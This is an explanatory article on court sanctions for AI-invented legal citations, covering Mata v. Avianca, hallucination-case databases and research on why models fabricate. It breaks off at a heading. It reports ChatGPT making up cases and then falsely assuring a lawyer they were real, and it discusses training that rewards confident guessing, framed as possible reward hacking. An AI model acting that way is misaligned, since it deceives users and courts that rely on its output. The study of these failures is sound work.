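# Court Sanctions for Citations Invented by AI, and What They Show About Deployed Systems

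## What a false citation is and how one reaches a court

When people ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a legal argument, it often cites court decisions. Some of those decisions do not exist, and others exist but hold something different from what the chatbot claims. Lawyers and people representing themselves have put such text into court filings without checking it. Since 2023, judges have responded by ordering them to explain the citations, which can lead to a penalty. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grows from year to year.

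A false citation is one that misleads its reader about the law. The best-known kind is the fabricated case, a decision that no court issued. Understanding the subtler kinds requires knowing what a citation is for.

### The parts of a citation

American judges must follow the decisions of the courts above them, and they often follow other courts when the reasoning persuades them. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a statement about the law therefore points to an earlier decision in which a court accepted it. The judge and the opposing lawyer can look up the decision, check whether it supports the statement, and argue about it if it does not.

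*Mata v. Avianca* was the first prominent case about decisions invented by AI. Castel (2023), the federal judge in New York who heard it, wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that filing papers "without taking the necessary care in their preparation" abuses the judicial system and can be penalized. Castel supported this statement with a citation to *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.*, 496 U.S. 384, 398 (1990).

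| Part | In this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp. | The parties |
| Volume | 496 | The numbered book that holds the decision |
| Reporter | U.S. | The series of books, here *United States Reports* |
| First page | 384 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 398 | The exact page that supports the statement |
| Year | 1990 | When the court decided |
| Quotation | "without taking the necessary care…" | Words that must stand on page 398 |
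| Proposition | Careless filing is open to a penalty | The point of law that the decision must support |

The parenthesis holds only a year because *United States Reports* is a Supreme Court series. For a lower court, lawyers add the court's name, as in "(10th Cir. 1993)" for one of the regional federal courts of appeals. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database. For example, "2019 WL 1396975" is an item in Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters runs.

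Some parts of a citation take much more work to check than others. For most published decisions, anyone can type the volume, reporter and first page into a free website and see in seconds whether a decision with the right name comes up. Checking a quotation requires searching the decision's text, and checking the proposition it is cited for requires reading and understanding the decision.

### Five kinds of false citation

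Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, sorted the false citations in real filings into five kinds, according to which part is wrong.

A non-existent citation matches no decision. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in Nevada, a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In a case name mismatch, the name belongs to one real decision and the volume and page (or the database number) to another. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 2025 case in Pennsylvania, the plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a Pennsylvania state court decision, but the Westlaw number in the citation leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York.

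A wrong pincite names the right decision but the wrong page. In a brief from *United States v. Esquenazi*, a case that predates the spread of language models, Liu and colleagues found a reference to pages 815–16 of a decision where the correct page was 809. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) made a similar mistake in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in which the federal court of appeals for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi penalized a lawyer for AI-written falsehoods. The opinion cites page 151 for a passage in the *Mata* decision, which begins on page 443. Nobody is likely to lose a case over an error like that. A wrong pincite does harm mainly when no supporting passage exists.

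A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the cited decision does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (Colorado, 2025) quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* for a phrase about "the inherent power to police themselves", which does not appear in that decision. The brief in *Fletcher* had sixteen suspect quotations, including one cited to page 397 of *Cooter & Gell*, the decision in the table above: "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices." The case is real, the page falls inside it, and the sentence sounds like something the Supreme Court might have written, so a reader has to search the text to discover that the quotation is false.

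The last kind is the misrepresented case, a real decision cited for something that is not in it. A defense lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (Pennsylvania, 2025) cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains nothing on that subject. The *Fletcher* brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had affirmed it.

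A citation can be false in several ways at once, and real examples can be hard to classify. An invented case name attached to the volume and page of an unrelated decision would ordinarily be called a fabricated case, but it looks like a mismatch to someone who checks only the page. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresentation the kind of false citation most likely to distort the outcome of a case. This seems right, since a judge who looks up the citation finds a real decision and may stop there. Elrod observed in early 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations and false statements of law attached to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

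### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models trained further to answer requests. Citations follow a rigid pattern, so a model can produce a correctly formatted one whether or not the decision it cites exists.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Fabricated cases and the invented quotations in *Fletcher* are both hallucinations. People unfamiliar with hallucinations tend to assume that such a specific reference must have come from a real source.

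Retrieval means fetching documents from a database and giving them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. A legal research tool with retrieval can show the user the decision beside the answer. The model can still misread the decision or describe it wrongly.

### What a signature certifies

The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper filed, or the party personally if the party has no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

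A fake opinion is not existing law, as Castel pointed out, so it cannot support an argument under this rule. The rule also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a signer who learns after filing that a citation is false and keeps relying on it breaks the rule.

Rule 11 once stated that a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The drafters removed that sentence in 1993 as unnecessary, because nobody could meet the remaining obligations without reading the paper. Their confidence now looks optimistic, since lawyers often sign without considering what the act means, as Richmond (2025) observed in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

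How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the case. According to the drafters' notes, a judge should consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer relied on another lawyer, and should avoid using hindsight. Self-represented litigants face the same standard, though a judge may consider that they had no legal advice.

A penalty under Rule 11 can start in two main ways. The opponent can ask for one, but must first serve the request on the signer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The judge can also act alone by issuing a show-cause order, which describes specific conduct and orders the signer to explain why it did not break the rule. A signer who receives a show-cause order does not get the 21 days. For that reason, the appeals court that covers New York requires a judge who acts alone to find that the signer acted in subjective bad faith, whereas after an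 opponent's request it is enough that the filing was objectively unreasonable. Subjective bad faith includes knowing falsehood and conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is probably false and deliberately not checking.

Any penalty must go no further than deterrence requires. The court can order the signer to do something, such as attend training, or to pay money into court. It can make the signer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for the penalty.

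Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, even without a specific rule. This power matters where Rule 11 does not apply, as in appeals. Elrod's appellate court cited its inherent power and a separate appellate rule on lawyers' conduct. Castel relied on Rule 11 and named the inherent power as an alternative ground, which also required a finding of bad faith.

### Mata v. Avianca

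Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The suit began in state court, and Avianca moved it to federal court. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had brought the suit, could not practice there, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, became the lawyer of record, while Schwartz kept doing all the work.

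In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability, gives passengers two years to sue. Schwartz hoped to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year period. He said he had always worked in state courts, and his firm subscribed only to Fastcase, a research service that gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

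Schwartz's surviving prompts show that he began by telling ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and received a general discussion with no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz never asked what the law was, only for support for one side. On the day Castel imposed the penalty, he also rejected the argument and dismissed Mata's suit.

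The most important invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation is correctly formatted, but the volume and page belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court, and the docket number that ChatGPT supplied belongs to yet another case. Schwartz had only excerpts of the supposed decision. They begin with a wrongful death claim over George Scaria Varghese, then switch to Anish Varghese, who missed a flight from Bangkok because the airline had overbooked it. His bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the bankruptcy code to another without explanation, and the text stops without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and several of the decisions the text cites do not exist either.

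*Varghese* named a judge, Patrick Higginbotham, who belongs to a different appeals court from the one that supposedly decided the case. Castel remarked on the mismatch, but it did not by itself show that the case was fake, because Higginbotham sometimes sits on that other court, as his colleague Elrod later noted. Another fake, *Miller v. United Airlines*, was in one respect more dangerous than *Varghese* because it was attributed to the appeals court directly above Castel, whose published decisions he has to follow.

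LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied in five pages that they could not find most of the decisions, and they listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

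Castel could not find several of the cited cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time and lied that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. He attached excerpts of the invented decisions and attributed them to an unnamed "online database", without mentioning ChatGPT. He conceded that one decision could not be located.

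Castel (2023) then issued the first *Order to Show Cause* on May 4, requiring LoDuca to submit a written response and then appear at a hearing on June 8. On May 25, Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. The next day, Castel (2023) issued a second *Order to Show Cause*, which brought in Schwartz and added a charge that the April affidavit was falsely notarized.

The admission came with screenshots that made the case famous. Schwartz had typed "Is Varghese a real case" and asked whether the others were fake, and ChatGPT had produced answers that they were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The usual story, that a trusting lawyer checked with the chatbot before filing, is uncertain because Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he asked before one of the two filings. In June he swore that he had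 asked only after the first show-cause order, when he already suspected the cases were false, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the inconsistency against him.

The judge also counted against Schwartz his statement that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing, Schwartz conceded that after failing to find anything on Fastcase, he had done no research other than with ChatGPT.

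Because Castel was acting on his own initiative, carelessness alone was not enough for a penalty. Poor research, he wrote, would merely have been objectively unreasonable. But he found that both men had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept silent about that in the April affidavit. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about the vacation. Castel added that the two had "doubled down", and that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April.

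On June 22 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to send the decision to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel did not order an apology, reasoning that a forced one would not be sincere. He weighed the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the publicity they had already suffered when he set the amount. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and he awarded none.

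### From the model to the judge

A false citation takes the same path to court in almost every case. A model writes it, a tool presents it to a user, a person checks it or fails to, someone signs the filing, and the opponent or the court reads it. In *Mata*, the model and the tool were both ChatGPT, which showed Schwartz plausible excerpts of decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was in a position to check them. His one useful check was a search for *Varghese*, but when he didn't find the case, he explained its absence away, and LoDuca signed the filing.

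In other cases one person fills several of these roles. The lawyer in *Fletcher* used AI to draft the brief and signed it alone, and a self-represented litigant usually has nobody else to ask. The tool may be a chatbot or a legal research product that retrieves real decisions and displays them beside its answers. The last reader also varies. In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers were the first to report the missing cases. They had to look them up at the expense of their client, Avianca, when Schwartz could have done so on a free website before he sent LoDuca anything to sign.

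## What the case databases count and what they leave out

*Mata* is one row in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list that held 2,334 court decisions in late November 2026. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at the business school HEC Paris, started the list in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a problem in law (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most figures that journalists and scholars now quote come from this list. They are easy to misread because many false citations never lead to a decision he could list, and many listed decisions did not lead to a penalty.

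### What puts a decision on the list

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, but he includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

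Each row gives the court, the date, the kind of party, the AI tool, the errors and the outcome. For *Mata*, Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Some other rows from 2023 are less clear-cut. An Australian court thought an appellant might have had help from a program like ChatGPT. A row from Manchester is based on a news report, and there may never have been a formal decision. In Brazil, a lawyer was fined after sending an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT, but the row records no false citation.

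The fifty newest entries at the end of May 2026 are all dated May 19 to May 29. They give a fair idea of what the list usually looks like.

| Feature | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Court in the United States | 43 |
| Self-represented litigant | 30 |
| Lawyer | 20 |
| AI tool named | 6 |
| Fabricated case | 37 |
| Misrepresented case | 26 |
| False quotation from a case | 14 |
| Warning | 12 |
| No outcome recorded | 11 |
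| Show-cause order | 5 |
| Order to pay money | 5 |

The kinds of error overlap, since one filing can contain several. Only five of the fifty entries record anyone having to pay, and in two of those the amount was 100 dollars. Another five record only a show-cause order, with any penalty still undecided. Charlotin also marks three of the fifty with a "(2)", apparently because the same dispute had already produced an entry. The total is therefore not a count of sanctions or of lawyers. In mid-2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* wrongly attributed all 129 entries to lawyers.

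### How the total has grown

The list grew from those 129 entries to 212 by July 16, 2025, when *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025) passed that figure on to a mailing list for safety engineers. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the count at 719 around the turn of the year. The list reached 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026, and 1,522 at the end of that month. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave a count of 2,203 in October.

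Part of this growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin found late. Of the 2,203 entries in October, 1,264 dated from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The list held only about 719 entries at the start of 2026, so he must have added about 220 older decisions during the year, which raised the count for those earlier years by nearly a third. He relies on tips, targeted searches and automated extraction, and a decision can go unnoticed for months.

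This delay makes the apparent recent fall in cases harder to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He may be right, but the latest quarters have had the least time for cases found late to be added. If the third quarter eventually grows by the same proportion as the pre-2026 entries did, it will end at about 490, more than the first quarter has now. The fourth quarter is on course for only about 200, which looks too low for cases found late to explain entirely, though that projection is based on less than two months of data. A fair comparison would use each quarter's count at the same age, such as three months after the quarter ended.

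Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. In *Mata* the gap was almost four months, so a fall in decisions this autumn would partly reflect filings from the spring and summer.

The American total can be checked against two other counts, from Lexis and Westlaw, the two big commercial research services. Both put a warning on any decision that discusses citations they suspect an AI invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares the results of searches for those warnings in early June 2026 with Charlotin's American entries. The compilation by Liu and colleagues is not a separate check, because they merged their own finds with Charlotin's.

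| List | US decisions | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The three lists are close enough to suggest that Charlotin's judgment calls do not inflate the American total much. The biggest difference is in state courts, where he lists more than twice as many decisions as Westlaw.

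### Countries and parties

Those 1,058 American decisions made up about 70% of the list at the time. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States, so the share is weak evidence that Americans file more false citations than others.

Other people keep national lists with their own rules. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reported 284 Canadian judgments by mid-November, 37 of them from Quebec. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British entries in October, but Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed errors. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales. Its search covered undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. One of the cases, described in Bot Mutiny's *England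 and Wales Courts* (2026), concerned a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement, a request unrelated to citations. Because the rules differ, these totals can't meaningfully be added together, and they don't show that Canada has a worse problem than Britain.

Self-represented litigants account for most American entries. Their share barely changed over the year to October 2026, while the number of American entries rose more than fivefold. It was 58% in October 2025, about 60% in June 2026 and 59% in October 2026. The last figure comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that counted the rows in Charlotin's downloadable file.

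*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer have brought 16.94% of those filed since ChatGPT's release. By this rough comparison, self-represented litigants appear on the list far more often than their share of cases would suggest. That does not tell us how often they go wrong when they use AI, because they may use it for more of their drafting than lawyers do, and judges may read their filings with more suspicion. Lee classifies 64% of the British entries as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures cannot establish comparative error rates.

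### Which lawyers appear

The best study of the lawyers on the list is Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Pfefferkorn, who works at Stanford, downloaded Charlotin's data on October 9, 2025 and kept the American decisions that involved lawyers or paralegals. She removed one duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, which left 114. She read the orders to see whom the court or the opponent held responsible, and checked the docket when the orders did not make this clear. She took firm sizes from the firms' websites and from directories, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example because the lawyer had no website.

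Some cases involved several firms, so she counted 129 firms and public offices in all. Half (65) were lawyers practicing alone, and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 were larger firms, including K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than 1,000 lawyers. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and from the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were mostly matters such as bankruptcy and family cases, which do not fit that division.

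The court documents identified the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five.

Five lawyers appeared more than once. Four had two cases each, and a family-court lawyer had four within thirty days, so these five account for 12 of the 114 cases. All of them worked alone or in small firms. Repeat offenses have continued since. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court penalized a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports. Opponents and judges probably check a lawyer's filings more closely once that lawyer has been caught, which makes a second entry more likely than the first. That is one reason not to treat the entries as independent events.

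### What never reaches the list

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if the opponent or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds what the judge wrote. The UNC Law Library essay calls it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it.

The databases can miss a false citation at any of these steps. A judge may ignore a doubtful citation and decide the case on another ground. Rule 11's 21-day grace period also keeps some cases out of the count, because a signer who withdraws the filing in time may never receive an order about it. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, yet about two thirds of Charlotin's American entries are federal. It seems unlikely that federal filings contain false citations that much more often.

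Court opinions are a patchy record of AI failures in general. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared 559 federal opinions involving AI with documented AI incidents and found that the two sets differed in which harms appeared and how often.

### Are small firms more careless?

Nine out of ten firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo or small, but she also describes the American legal profession as dominated by such practices. If so, they would make up most of the sample even if all lawyers were equally careful. To compare firms by size, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings firms of each size submit, and nobody has those numbers.

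The side a lawyer represents also complicates the comparison. If small firms mostly sue on behalf of individuals, then the excess of plaintiffs' lawyers and the excess of small firms largely overlap. These firms would also tend to face opponents who can afford to look up every citation, as Avianca's lawyers did, so they would get caught more often for the same mistake.

A researcher could find out whether small firms file more invented citations by drawing filings at random from firms of each size, checking every citation to the same standard, and asking the signers whether they had used AI. If small firms still did worse, that would not prove they were careless, because they may have nobody to check their work or no subscription to a good research service.

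### Is ChatGPT the worst tool?

ChatGPT is the most frequently named tool in every count. In October 2026, Vaquill found that 117 of 587 entries involving American lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those involved ChatGPT or one of the models behind it, and 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that people who were caught had most often used chatbots.

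ChatGPT's popularity could fully explain its share of the named tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. If half of all AI-assisted legal drafting happens in ChatGPT, it will account for about half of the named tools even if it invents citations no more often than its competitors.

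The entries that name a tool are also an unrepresentative sample. Four out of five entries name no tool, and these are usually labeled "Implied". A tool's name generally becomes known because the person who signed the filing volunteers it or the judge insists. Someone who relied on a respected legal product has an incentive to say so, since that sounds more responsible. Schwartz's side, by contrast, called ChatGPT an "online database" until Castel threatened a penalty. Some people may also write "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot. These biases work in opposite directions, and the list doesn't show which is stronger.

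Courts could improve the data with little effort by asking for the product, the version and the prompts in every show-cause order. To turn the answers into error rates, we would also need the AI companies' figures on how much legal drafting people do with each product. Experiments that put the same questions to several tools don't require those figures, and are a much better basis for ranking the tools.

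### Are errors becoming more frequent?

The list is about eighteen times as long as it was in mid-2025. The number of AI-assisted filings has surely grown too, so the longer list does not mean that a given filing is now more likely to contain a false citation. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 6,423 federal civil cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before it.

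Cohen-Sasson also checked the wording of their complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for signs of AI in civil rights cases and a group of cases under other statutes. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, an estimated 13.9% were drafted with AI, after subtracting the share that the same test wrongly flags in complaints from before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints contain more citations than the others. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found in their tests that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document. A filing with more citations is more likely to include a false one, even if each citation is as reliable as before. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for, so they probably catch a larger share of the false citations.

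Some people conclude that the problem is negligible because they divide by the total number of lawsuits, which includes many in which nobody used AI or wrote a legal argument. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, calculates that there is one documented American case for every 41,000 cases filed since January 2023. Clio concedes that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher than the documented one. Charlotin also suggests, more informally, that the problem is small: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

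Measuring a trend would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings each quarter and finding out which filings involved AI. The sample should include filings from before 2022, because lawyers made citation errors long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues found several such errors when they ran their checking software on old briefs to state supreme courts. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal by Oliver Roberts to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a complete count of penalties but miss any errors that nobody caught.

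### Are subtler errors replacing fabricated cases?

Others, including Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, have taken up Elrod's remark about subtler errors. As more people run a quick search for each case before filing, fabricated cases should give way to errors that such a search does not catch.

So far the list offers only weak support. In October 2026, according to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 entries (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, but a single total cannot show a change over time. Among the fifty entries from late May, 37 still involved a fabricated case, and only six consisted solely of false quotations or misrepresented cases.

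Of those fifty entries, 26 involved a misrepresented case, and 23 of those also involved a fabricated one. The most likely explanation is that when judges cannot find one case, they start to read the others closely, and they have no such prompt when every case exists. If so, the list undercounts misrepresented cases, especially in filings by people who checked that their cases exist. It could also show a shift toward misrepresentation that never happened, simply because judges had begun to read more carefully.

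A convincing test would take random filings from 2024 and 2026 and have lawyers read every cited decision without knowing which year each filing came from. Reading every cited decision is slow and expensive, so busy judges seldom do it.

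## Why language models invent citations, and how often they do

Charlotin's list cannot show how often a language model gets a citation wrong, because nobody counts the citations that were right. An experiment can measure this, because a researcher can keep everything a model writes and look up every case it cites. The most thorough such experiment on American cases found error rates from about 1% to about 25%, depending on the model.

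### A regular form and an arbitrary fact

The citation for the fake *Varghese* decision was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Most of it follows rules that a model can pick up from any large collection of legal writing. "F.3d" goes with federal appeals courts such as the 11th Circuit. The volume number is also partly predictable, because F.3d volumes run roughly in order of date and volume 925 contains decisions from 2019.

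Nothing about a dispute between a passenger and an airline implies that the decision starts on page 1339 rather than page 1204, so a model can only get the page number right if it was in the training data. Famous decisions appear in thousands of documents, always with the same numbers, but an ordinary decision may appear once or never. The model can produce a citation that looks perfect for either kind of decision.

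### Kalai's argument: writing is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses this intuition mathematically. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

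They compare writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting only the statements to which it gives a high probability. If this judge often confuses true statements with false ones, the model must give a fair amount of probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible but false. The result applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

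g ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | When the question is where a case was published |
|---|---|---|
| g | Share of the model's output that is false | How often it gives a wrong volume or page |
| c | Share of the test that the model misjudges | How often it confuses right and wrong locations |
| V/E | Number of valid statements divided by number of plausible false ones | Close to zero, since one location is right and a great many are wrong |
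| δ | Miscalibration: the gap between how often the model writes statements it rates as likely and how often such statements occur in real text | Usually small after pretraining |

In words, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging.

The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. Suppose the judge accepts every statement that the model has a probability above 1/E of writing, and so wrongly accepts a tenth of the E false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. In the test, the same mistakes add only a twentieth to the judging error.

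The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up a tenth of real text. If δ is small, about a tenth of the model's output also consists of statements to which it assigns low probability. Valid statements can account for very little of that tenth, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest must be false statements.

When facts follow no pattern, a model judging whether a statement is true can do little better than guess, and its error rate when writing such statements can approach 100%. The error rate depends on how many of the facts the model has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly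 has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species the collector has never caught. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is g ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ. Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples, the square-root term is about half a percentage point, so s dominates.

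The theorem assumes that the right answers are completely random, which is only partly true of case citations, because a case's date narrows down the volume. It also applies better to fabricated cases than to misrepresented ones, since what a court held is seldom arbitrary. In an earlier version of the theory, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is anything the source of the training documents could contain, so even a misquotation that lawyers had copied from brief to brief would count. The 2025 version assumes training data without errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors.

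Hallucinations are not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the inequality, because such a program no longer imitates the text it learned from and so has a large δ.

### Why the guessing survives further training

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the model from a predictor of text into an assistant. They could teach it to admit ignorance at this stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they often teach it to guess instead, because of how the industry grades models.

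Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right about where a case was published. A guess scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know". They want benchmarks to penalize wrong answers. Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the average score when the search finds nothing useful.

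Models seem to guess when lawyers would want them to abstain. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) turned 1,000 American court decisions into research questions and asked 21 models without search to name the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named specific cases instead of expressing uncertainty.

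A real and relevant case counted against the model if the court happened not to cite it, so that 94% is not a fabrication rate. The instructions also told the models to list citations directly, which did not encourage them to abstain. When Chen and colleagues told the models to say if they were uncertain, the models abstained more, but the citations they gave were no more accurate. The same models scored between 40 and 96 on tasks where they only had to check a citation. The grading differs too much for a strict comparison, but these scores are what one would expect if checking a citation is easier than writing one.

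### Is the grading really to blame?

Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that a mathematical analysis cannot show how much each contributes in practice, and tries to separate the two. Naboulsi presents the study as a complement to their theory rather than a correction of it.

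Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no source, so any citation in an answer to those had to be false. After publishing the study's hypotheses, Naboulsi put the questions to twelve versions of models that anyone can download, some from before post-training and some from after it.

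Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. The low starting figure is consistent with the theorem, because a model that has only learned to continue text probably often gives no citation. In post-trained models, fabrication also rose sharply when the prompt asked for citations. A prompt that asked only for an equally long answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

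This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where making something up is most tempting, and it did not. A simpler explanation for the remaining results is that post-trained models follow instructions, and they were told to give citations. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

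Both explanations lead to the same advice for lawyers, which is to avoid repeatedly asking a chatbot for more cases. Schwartz did this with ChatGPT, and Naboulsi's results suggest that it is likely to produce fake ones.

### The first measurements

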